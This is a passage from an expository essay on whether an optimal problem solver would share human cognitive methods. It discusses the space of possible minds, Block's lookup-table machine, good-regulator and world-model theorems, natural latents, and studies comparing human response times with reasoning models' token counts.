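But a difference of degree can be large enough to change which method is best, as it was for the letter sorter. Speech carries roughly 40 bits of information per second, while a fast network link carries 10 billion. Copying a terabyte of memory takes about 13 minutes over that link and would take more than 6,000 years in speech. Communication still uses some of the machine's resources, but it lets machines share whole memories, which people can't do.

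The argument from human limits therefore has to be assessed separately for each feature of human cognition. It gives good reason to expect that an optimal solver with copyable memory would explore more and teach its copies less, but much weaker reason to expect that an optimal solver would lack subgoals or efficient codes.

*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes measuring a system's competence separately from how close its constraints are to human ones. This would make the third premise easier to test, but it wouldn't establish the conclusion, because solvers with different constraints can still use the same procedure, as the child and the computer do when they multiply.

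### The space of possible minds

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on particular limits. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying the structure of the whole space of possible minds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many. That doesn't mean they work in different ways, since adding a useless line to a program gives a new program that works the same way.

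Bostrom argues that human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in that space, he says, because their brains had the same layers and the same types of neurons. Their personalities seem very different to us only because we compare people with other people. An intelligent alien might care about food, injury or offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

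Bostrom's example is about goals, and a solver with a strange goal could still use a familiar method. A machine whose only goal was to count sand might count it exactly as a person would. The size of the space supports a conclusion about unfamiliar procedures only if procedures vary as freely as goals do.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued more generally that a statement about every mind a trillion bits can specify has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. He uses this as a warning against generalising from humans to all minds, which is reasonable, but a general statement can be true however many cases it covers. For example, Legg proved that every computable predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself.

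We can also infer little about optimal solvers from the size of the space, because hardly any of these programs solve anything. Whether an optimal solver would think like a human depends on how much the good solvers vary and which of them a search or training process would reach.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* shows how badly counting can mislead. It responds to a different argument, that AI systems will probably become deceptive because there are more ways to be deceptive than honest, but the response applies here too. It describes a neural network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of rules that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these rules get nearly every other sum wrong. Judging by the count, the network should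 fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

The network can learn the bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers rewarded networks for failing on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on others, and their settings were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training avoided these solutions and reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples.

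*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) helps explain this. Its experiments used small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations and so allow 2¹²⁸ different rules. The researchers set the networks' connections at random 100 million times and recorded which rule each setting produced. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, but the probability of getting any particular one falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so simple rules come up about as often as complex ones even though there are far fewer of them. When the random settings varied eight times as widely, however, the networks strongly favoured complex rules.

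These results undermine the step from "most possible minds are unlike ours" to "an optimal solver would probably be unlike us". They don't show that such a solver would be like us, because a preference for simple rules may not favor human ones. A network's correct sums also don't show how it adds. It might carry digits from column to column, as a child does, or use some other method.

A better version of the argument would make a claim about what training produces. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that AI systems trained by methods like today's will be fundamentally alien, with preferences very different from ours. Objections about counting don't apply to this claim because it is about training. The essay criticizes them for supporting the claim with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence, and for not stating it in a form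 that data could refute.

In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that different pressures shape animals and language models. Animals evolved in a dangerous physical world where failing at any task could mean death, and social animals had to keep track of friends and enemies. Language models first learn to imitate human text. Further training rewards them for completing tasks, and companies select the versions that users like. Karpathy expects these pressures to produce a very different kind of intelligence, but acknowledges that language models remain rooted in human intelligence because they learn from human writing.

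This is a problem for the third premise, because a solver that learns from human writing doesn't have an entirely separate history. Bostrom discusses a more extreme case, a detailed computer emulation of a particular human brain. He suggests that it might inherit the person's motives, though copying errors or later changes could corrupt them. The same would apply to its methods of thinking. An emulation that could copy its memories and run for centuries would be free of two of Griffiths's limits, but it could still start out solving problems as the original person did. It would have good reasons to change its methods, but how far they moved from human ones would depend on which improvements it could find from that starting point.

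## Features that every capable solver must have

An optimal solver whose limits and history differ from ours would still face some of the same problems. If solving them requires, say, a model of how the world works, then the solver would share at least that much with people. Several theorems support claims of this kind, but most of them concern what information a successful solver must contain, not how it represents or uses that information.

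### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to show that success requires no particular structure. The machine stores every conversation that two people could type in an hour, provided that one party's remarks all make sense. Programmers decide what makes sense, perhaps by imagining how Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

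Block imagined a machine that would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because it only repeats what its programmers thought of in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes behind it, though these needn't resemble human ones. He also imagined Martians who behave like us but have a very different psychology, and thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

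An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. A smaller table stores one reply to each possible series of remarks by the judge, so only the judge's 50 remarks vary, but it still grows very fast as the conversation gets longer.

| Exchanges | Time | Replies, if the judge has 10¹⁵ possible remarks | Replies, if the judge has only 10 |
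|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 10³⁰ | 100 |
| 6 | 7 minutes | 10⁹⁰ | 1 million |
| 50 | 1 hour | 10⁷⁵⁰ | 10⁵⁰ |

The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the table would need more replies than that within about seven minutes of conversation. Even with only ten possible remarks at each turn, an hour of conversation would require about as many replies as there are atoms in the Earth.

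Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he was arguing against a definition of intelligence. That is a fair answer, but size matters for any solver that could physically exist. People converse for hours with a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so they must produce their replies from something vastly smaller than the machine's lookup table. Any other physical solver would have to do the same by exploiting regularities in language and in the world.

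This still allows many kinds of solver. Block's other example is a computer that simulates every particle in someone's body and types whatever that person would type. Unlike the table, it needs no extra memory for a longer conversation. It contains all the information behind the person's replies, but in a form that no person uses to think.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seemed to prove that regulating a system successfully requires a model of it. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem applied to the brain, which would have to model its environment to keep the organism alive efficiently.

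Conant and Ashby's setup consists of a system, a regulator and an outcome that depends on both. For a thermostat, these are the weather, the heating and the room temperature. The system's states occur with fixed probabilities, and the proof assumes that the regulator sees each state perfectly. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by *entropy*. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. It doesn't measure whether the outcome is desirable, so a thermostat that always keeps a living room dangerously hot, at exactly the same temperature, is optimal.

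By the good regulator theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. In an example from *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a regulator sometimes gets outcome A and sometimes outcome B in one of three equally likely states, so that A occurs five times in six overall. The entropy of the outcomes is 0.65 bits. It would be zero if the regulator always chose the action that leads to A, so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions with the same outcome, but the simplest ones don't.

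Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's states. That function can be constant, so by this definition a blackout blind that stays down to keep a room dark in all weather is a model of the weather. They also acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models even in this sense, though they consider these needlessly complex.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator, including those that see only part of their environment. An observer lists combinations of agent state and environment state from which nothing ever goes wrong. The observer can then interpret each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the matching states. These beliefs form a model of the environment, and they change consistently with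 new evidence. The model may be trivial, as with a doorstop, which has only one state and so has "beliefs" that never change. Virgo and colleagues regard the model as part of an observer's interpretation, since another observer could interpret the same system differently.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, by John Wentworth, gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives information in two stages, and the second stage determines which of many tasks it faces. It must make the best possible decisions while remembering as little as possible from the first stage.

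For example, suppose someone studies the weather in the morning and will be able to bet on rain in the afternoon, at odds that aren't yet known. Paying 65 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains is worthwhile if the evidence puts the chance of rain at 70 percent, but not if it puts it at 60 percent, so the bettor has to remember the probability. Remembering anything more about the evidence would waste memory, because two different sets of clouds and barometer readings that both imply 70 percent call for the same bets at any odds.

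In general, the regulator must store the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has seen. Wentworth's proof doesn't determine how the regulator encodes them. The proof also applies only when all of its conditions hold, so a regulator with one fixed task or plenty of spare memory might store something else.

### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied what an agent needs to know to cope with changes. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had an unfamiliar treatment and must decide which patients are at most risk without experimenting on them. The doctor has to know what causes what, not just which symptoms usually accompany which diseases. If the treatment lowers fevers, a normal temperature no longer suggests that the patient is well.

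A *causal model* specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that doesn't affect the environment. They assume that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. They also assume that when the environment changes in any of a large set of ways, the agent knows what has changed and does nearly as well as possible. These changes include forcing any variable to a chosen value, and random mixtures of such changes. Richens and Everitt prove that, except in rare finely balanced cases, one can then reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the agent's score from its decisions alone. The reconstruction is exact for a perfect agent, but for an imperfect one it may omit weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities are roughly proportional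 to how far the agent falls short of the best possible score, when that gap is small.

The proof finds the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches. Suppose a disease causes a fever in 80 percent of cases, and an agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether a patient has a fever. An experimenter tells the agent that each patient will be given the disease with probability q, and otherwise a drug that prevents fever. The chance of a fever is then 0.8q, which exceeds 0.5 when q exceeds 0.625, so a perfect agent starts predicting fevers at that point. Someone who sees the switch can calculate the strength of the causal link as 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8.

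If fevers caused the disease instead, a good agent would predict that giving people the disease wouldn't make a fever more likely. Records of who had the disease and who had a fever could fit either explanation, so the agent needs more than statistics from an unchanged environment.

The converse also holds, because an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any such change, and for other goals too. But few real solvers have to handle every possible change, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to have a less complete model.

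### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that faces new goals in an environment that stays the same. Researchers use "world model" for many different things, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In the 2025 paper, it means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one given state to another.

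The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees which one it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can then estimate any transition probability p from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

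√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a faulty drinks machine delivers a drink 70 percent of the time. An observer who doesn't know this rate lets a robot choose between two goals. The robot can press a green button and then try to get *at most* k drinks from ten attempts, or press a red button and then try to get *more than* k.

| k | Chance of at most k drinks | Chance of more than k | Best button |
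|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

A perfect robot switches to green at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. It would switch there only if the true probability were between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 1,000 attempts instead of ten, the range would be about 0.001 wide.

The method also works with an imperfect robot. If the robot is guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.5), it might press the wrong button when the two chances are fairly close. With ten attempts, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. With 1,000 attempts, which make about 2,000 subgoals, the formula limits the error to about 0.02.

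In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The models' average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the number of subgoals that the agents could handle well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that an agent can't fully see.

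An agent that cares only about its next step doesn't need a world model. To get a drink immediately from one of two machines, it only has to know which is more reliable, so we can't use its choice to put a bound on how reliable either machine is. Even an agent with long-term goals needn't know much about very rare events. It may also know less about causes than Richens and Everitt's agent, because an agent can plan for any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

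Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The robot might contain only the rule "red up to 6, green from 7". That rule determines the probability to within about 0.05, though the robot never represents the probability as a number. A table like Block's, with the right action for every goal and every history, would also satisfy the theorem.

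A table that lists an action for each possible history would again be very large. With twenty states and five actions, there are about 10¹³ possible histories of ten states, but at most 2,000 transition probabilities. A solver with limited memory would therefore do better to store something like the probabilities and calculate its actions from them. It could calculate them by looking ahead step by step, as a person might, or by a method that nobody would recognise as planning.

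### When one solver's concepts translate into another's

Two solvers could have accurate models and still divide up the world so differently that neither could understand the other. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell worked out when translation is guaranteed. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but use different hidden variables, or *latents*, to explain it. For example, a person might explain several thermometers' readings by the room's temperature, while another agent uses a quantity that has no human name.

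For observations that come in two parts, a latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* for someone who knows the latent, neither part gives any further help in predicting the other.
- *Redundancy:* one can work out the latent from either part alone.

Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 20,000 times and records the results in two books of 10,000 tosses each. If a reader knows the coin's bias, the first book doesn't help them predict the second. A reader who doesn't know the bias can estimate it from either book alone, usually to within one percentage point. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent. If each book contained only three tosses, a reader could not estimate the bias well from either one, so the second condition would fail.

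Suppose that another agent uses a different latent that also makes the two books independent. If this latent left the bias uncertain, the first book would reveal the bias and so help to predict the second, which contradicts independence. The agent must therefore be able to calculate the bias from its own latent. It may not be possible to calculate the latent from the bias, however. For example, if the latent is the whole contents of the first book, nobody can reconstruct it from the bias. When both latents are natural, each can be calculated from the other.

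Wentworth and Lorell proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for the guarantee. They also have an unproven intuition that solvers that can pass only a little information between their parts will use natural latents, because a natural latent is the least information that connects the observations.

The guarantee also assumes that both agents make the same predictions. An optimal solver might predict things that people can't, and the concepts behind those extra predictions might have no human equivalent. Even where translation is possible, the agents have to discover which of their concepts correspond. One agent might store the coin's bias as a single number and the other as a pattern spread over thousands of connections.

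### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are *universal explainers*, who can in principle understand anything that can be explained. With enough time and paper, a person can carry out any computation, and Deutsch sees no limit to people's ability to invent new explanations and criticise them. He concludes that an alien or a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory, and that people can increase both by using computers.

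The claim about computation is well established, but nobody has proved the claim about explanations. Carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. Block gives the example of someone who understands only English but memorises the right replies for a conversation in Chinese.

Even if Deutsch is right about what people could understand, solvers that can solve the same problems can differ greatly in method and efficiency. Given unlimited time, universal search can find any checkable answer that a person can, but it has no explanations. Schoolbook multiplication and Karatsuba's method can multiply the same numbers, but Karatsuba's is far faster for long ones, even on the same computer with the same memory.

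Deutsch could reply that people discovered Karatsuba's method and can learn it. That is a reason to hope that people could eventually understand how an optimal solver works, if the explanation is short enough to follow in a lifetime, but not to expect that they already think like one.

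## Whether people and machines find the same problems hard

Theorems about capable solvers don't show how those solvers work internally, so researchers have looked for evidence in people and existing machines, often by comparing which questions take each the longest. If some instances are hard in themselves, they should slow people down too, whatever method people use.

### People near the threshold

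Researchers at the University of Melbourne tested this with yes-or-no versions of three NP-hard problems. They gave 24 people satisfiability puzzles with five variables. Each condition appeared as a light bulb with three switches, and participants had up to 110 seconds to decide whether some setting of the switches would light every bulb. Another 23 people looked at maps of 20 cities and had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a route of at most a given length could connect them all.

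The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment on the knapsack problem. In that experiment, people had 25 seconds to decide whether any selection from six items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

All three problems have a phase transition, a threshold near which programs tend to need the most computation. People also made more mistakes near this threshold in all three.

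| Problem | Size | Correct answers overall | Fall in the odds of a correct answer near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 5 variables | 87% | about 5-fold |
| Shortest route | 20 cities | 85% | about 8-fold |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 83% | about 4-fold |

A five-fold fall in the odds would take someone from 95 percent correct to 79 percent.

In the knapsack task, everyone had the same fixed time. In the other two, participants could answer when they were ready. They took longer near the threshold, by about 16 seconds for satisfiability and 5 seconds for routes, but still did worse. However, the satisfiability puzzles well past the threshold took the longest. They had 35 conditions, compared with 24 near the threshold and 10 in the least constrained puzzles, so there was more to read.

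The researchers also measured how close each question was to the limit of what is possible. If the shortest route on a map is 1,000 kilometres, it is harder to tell whether a route of 990 kilometres exists than whether one of 700 does. This closeness accounted for 74 percent of the variation in accuracy among route puzzles and 47 percent among knapsack puzzles, but only 17 percent among satisfiability puzzles.

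Even on route puzzles that had no solution, participants did better when the target was further out of reach. Someone who tried one route after another would spend about as long on every unsolvable puzzle, because no attempt would succeed and there isn't time to try them all. The researchers infer that people can rule out whole groups of options without trying each one. The result excludes blind trial and error but is consistent with many other methods.

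These instances were so small that a computer could check every possible answer in well under a second, since five variables have 32 possible settings and six items have 64 possible selections. The threshold is also less sharp at this size, and half of the random five-variable puzzles had a solution at 4.8 conditions per variable, rather than the 4.27 for large ones. More importantly, every puzzle of a given kind had the same number of variables, cities or items, so we can't use the experiments to learn how human effort grows with input size, which is what problem complexity measures. They do show that a property that makes large random instances hard for programs also makes small ones hard for people.

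### Seconds and tokens

Reasoning models let researchers compare people and machines question by question, because the models write out intermediate steps that can be counted. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the number of tokens a model writes before answering predicts how long people take to answer the same question. They counted tokens rather than seconds because a model's running time depends on the computer it runs on.

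The version published in November 2025 covered seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about everyday situations. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and the ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Fedorenko found the match striking because the engineers who build reasoning models aren't trying to make them think like people.

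*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives an average correlation of 0.57 between token counts and human response times within each task for DeepSeek-R1, the main model in the study. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives the range as 0.34 to 0.89. A correlation of 0.57 means that one quantity accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

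The correlation across tasks was 0.97. It is this high partly because it compares averages for whole tasks, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions and people. In Davidson's own experiment, the correlation was 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions but 0.85 to 0.93 after averaging over groups of similar decisions.

### Two sorting programs

The journal later published three critical letters, each with a reply from de Varda's team. In one letter, Marin Dujmović used the analogy of a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave in correlated ways without sharing a mechanism.

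Sorting programs are a simple example. One program repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Another splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the results. The table gives the approximate number of comparisons each needs to sort a shuffled list.

| Items in the list | Swapping neighbours | Merging halves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 540 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 8,700 |
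| 10,000 | 50 million | 120,000 |

The correlation is above 0.999 if one takes logarithms of both counts, as Hu and Wang do with tokens and response times. The two programs use quite different methods, and one is over 400 times slower on the longest list, but their counts correlate because longer lists are harder to sort by either method.

If two solvers both work harder on harder problems, their effort will correlate in this way, so agreement about difficulty is weak evidence that they work alike. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives the general principle that data are poor evidence for a claim if the test was unlikely to show that the claim was false. The correlation does count against solvers whose effort doesn't depend on difficulty. Block's conversation machine, for instance, would look up an answer to a riddle as quickly as a reply to "good morning".

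De Varda's team replied that the match between people and models still needs an explanation. They say it concerns how much effort a problem requires, and they don't claim that people and models use the same algorithm. That reading largely resolves the dispute, but it also removes most of the support for the idea that reasoning models think like people.

### Does the model need all those tokens?

In another letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues object that de Varda's team assumed the correlations were causal. As Hu and Wang describe it, Vankov's team changed the reasoning-effort setting of OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote lengthy working for questions as trivial as 2 + 2. Models may therefore have learned to write at length about certain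 kinds of question, whether or not the question requires it.

De Varda's team replied that the length of a model's working is linked to accuracy and varies with the main sources of difficulty in a problem. In their view, the 2 + 2 example shows only that models write some minimum amount about every problem.

Hu and Wang examined the effort setting more closely, testing two models at three settings on six of the original tasks. The correlation with human response times was about 0.89 across tasks at every setting, and the correlation within tasks barely changed either. They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems. But the setting hardly affected how much the models wrote, and it made almost no difference in arithmetic. Hu and Wang say that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting didn't change the length, and their statistical tests were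 inconclusive. The same problem weakens the experiment by Vankov and colleagues, because a setting that barely changes how much a model writes can't be used to test whether writing more improves the answers.

Hu and Wang's results on arithmetic are more informative. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, two numbers versus three, one digit versus two, and sums without a carry versus sums with one. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind, just as people take longer on it. That count somewhat overstates the evidence, because Hu and Wang ran each of 16 comparisons at three nearly equivalent settings.

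A carry makes some methods of adding harder but not others. An ordinary processor, for example, adds 27 + 38 as quickly as 21 + 32. People were reliably slower with a carry when the sum was in digits, but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. This is modest evidence that both add column by column. That would be unsurprising, since children learn that method at school and models learn from text that explains it.

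In the third letter, Y. Hu questions whether tokens measure thinking at all. The steps a model writes might help it produce more text without recording the computation behind its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30 to 60 percent of the steps had minimal effect on models' answers to mathematics questions. De Varda's team replied that the number of steps can track how much thinking a problem takes even if the steps aren't a faithful record of it. That is true, but the measure is rough when so many of the steps counted have little effect on the answer.

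Writing out long working isn't enough to make a model match people in which problems it finds hard. Hu and Wang cite an experiment that compared reasoning models trained with rewards for correct answers to weaker models trained to imitate their written steps. The stronger models' average correlation with human times was 0.64. The imitators wrote in the same style, but their correlation was only 0.34. The stronger models therefore seem to have learned something from the rewards about where effort is useful.

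### Setting the difficulty in advance

Most of these studies infer difficulty from how long people take. Davidson instead decided beforehand which questions would be hard, then asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur, it depends on other things, such as the topic or the replies.

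People took 31 percent longer when both posts contained the same slur, and the models wrote between 51 and 306 percent more. Because the posts differed by design, Davidson can say that the similarity of the slurs caused the extra effort by both people and models. The task also had no correct answer that the models could have learned from rewards.

Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs were identical. This suggests that the model checks the most important feature first and considers others only if the first doesn't settle the matter. People may do the same, but Davidson's evidence for that is their response times. A sensible solver with limited time would have reason to work this way whether or not it resembled a person.

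Lee et al. (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, compared two kinds of difficulty in tasks that a simple machine with a fixed set of states could solve. An example would be tracking a ball hidden under one of several cups as the cups are swapped. The state is the cup that hides the ball, and each swap is a step. Models reasoned at greater length on questions with more steps, but the number of possible states made no difference. In the example, a model would need more tokens for more swaps but not for more cups. A similar experiment with people could test whether the same two quantities matter to them.

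In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) chose questions whose form gives little sign of their difficulty. Each gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

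Arthur tested 120 people on a total of 160 questions. People took longer on longer questions, with a correlation of 0.67, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. After that, the correlations with people were between 0.23 and 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when asked to think step by step, and DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not reliably higher. At least on these questions, special training in reasoning explains less of the match than one might have thought.

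People and models also tended to get the same questions wrong. People were right 82.5 percent of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8 percent of the time on the rest, which is slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Shared errors are usually better evidence of a shared method than shared delays are, because there are many ways to be wrong, but this applies less when each question has only two options. Some of the questions DeepSeek-R1 missed may also be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, in which case any two competent solvers would "fail" them together.

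### When people give up

Two solvers can agree on which puzzles are hard and still respond to the difficulty differently. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed data from de Varda's study to look for such a difference. The main comparison covered about 4,100 human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles, along with attempts by six reasoning models.

The models tended to produce longer working on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30 for the five models that Wang could compare reliably. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts ran about 26 percent longer than their successful ones. When Wang analysed people and models together, the ratio of time on successes to time on failures was about half as large for models as for people (a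 difference of −0.66 in natural logarithms).

A correlation could miss this. Suppose that on an easy puzzle a person spends 50 seconds when they succeed and 40 when they fail, while a model writes 1,000 tokens when it succeeds and 1,250 when it fails. If all four figures double on a hard puzzle, the person's times and the model's token counts rise in proportion, even though only the person tends to stop early when an attempt is going badly.

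Wang's resource-rational explanation is that people should stop when another minute is unlikely to help enough to be worth the time, and many seem to have done so. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Working longer has no downside for a model unless its training penalized length. If training rewarded length for its own sake, a model might even continue after it had stopped making progress.

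The results could have other explanations. The data don't identify the participants, so the human pattern could appear without anyone giving up, if careful people both take longer and solve more puzzles. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle, after adjusting for how much each model usually writes. The models also failed most of the ARC puzzles they tried (DeepSeek-R1 got 237 of 298 wrong), and stronger models might behave differently.

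The reversal didn't appear in every task either. It was weaker in questions about everyday situations. In a task about relations between objects, Wang analysed people and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both, though each model made only five to eight errors. A joint analysis of the questions both groups answered still found a difference between them.

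Wang proposes an experiment to test whether longer reasoning makes models more accurate. Researchers would run the same model on the same puzzle many times, with a random token limit for each run. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, reasoning at length is a good strategy, even though it sometimes ends in a long failure. If accuracy levels off while the reasoning gets longer, most of the extra tokens are wasted.

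### Tests that could tell methods apart

One can find out which sorting program is running by keeping the length of the list constant and changing its order. Two well-chosen lists of the same length reveal more about the method than many shuffled lists of different lengths. The swapping program makes 999 comparisons on a list of 1,000 items that is already sorted, if it stops after a pass without any swaps, and 499,500 on the same list in reverse. The merging program makes about 5,000 in both cases.

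Psychologists can test which method a person or model uses by choosing questions for which plausible methods predict different patterns of difficulty. For example, people have more trouble comparing 71 with 65 than 79 with 65, which is known as the distance effect. If a model did too, that would suggest that it uses something like a rough sense of quantity instead of just comparing first digits.

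In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards and choose which two they must turn over to test a rule of the form "if one side has this, the other side has that". People do better with realistic rules, such as one about who may drink alcohol, than with arbitrary ones, even though the logic is the same. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that three older models, including GPT-3.5, also did better with realistic rules. A program that applied logic to the form of the rule would do equally well with both kinds.

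Models don't share every human weakness, however. Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. Learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, but people usually lower their estimate by too little. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, most language models didn't make this mistake. They treated the stated causes more like rules, whereas people seemed to allow for unmentioned causes.

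Another approach is to divide a task into parts. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which the solver first chooses what evidence to collect and then draws a conclusion from it. They compared both people and models against nearly optimal strategies for each part. This design can distinguish a solver that collects better evidence from one that makes better use of it, even if both get the same final score. Extended reasoning greatly improved how well models used the evidence.

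Researchers can also build different models and compare how well they predict human performance. *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* did this for vision, using data from 20 people who judged whether the objects in 96 photographs were animate. Some of the networks were recurrent, which means they process an image repeatedly and feed their results back in. Others passed the image through a series of layers once, but could stop partway. One of these performed the same sequence of operations as a recurrent network but didn't have to reuse its connections. Both designs can take longer on harder images, so a simple correlation with human response times wouldn't have been enough to choose between them. The recurrent networks predicted those times better.

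Even a test that distinguishes between methods can't always show why two solvers use the same one. A language model might favour realistic rules because that is an efficient way to reason with limited resources, or because it learned from text by people who reason that way. Only the first explanation would give us a reason to expect the same of an optimal solver. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need solvers that learned without human examples, such as programs that learn a game only by playing against themselves.

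## Whether strong solvers use human concepts and methods

Some strong chess solvers learned nothing from human games. A computer can use the rules alone to work out perfect play for positions with few pieces, and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any person by playing against itself. If such solvers share concepts or methods with people, they can't have copied them from people. But nobody has proved that AlphaZero or any language model is optimal.

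### Perfect play that experts can't explain

A computer builds an endgame table backwards from checkmate. For a given set of pieces, it first finds every position in which Black is checkmated, then those in which White can mate in one move, then those in which Black can't avoid being mated on the next move, and so on. A program with the finished table plays perfectly just by looking up its moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that the correct line sometimes looks artificial and contains counter-intuitive moves.

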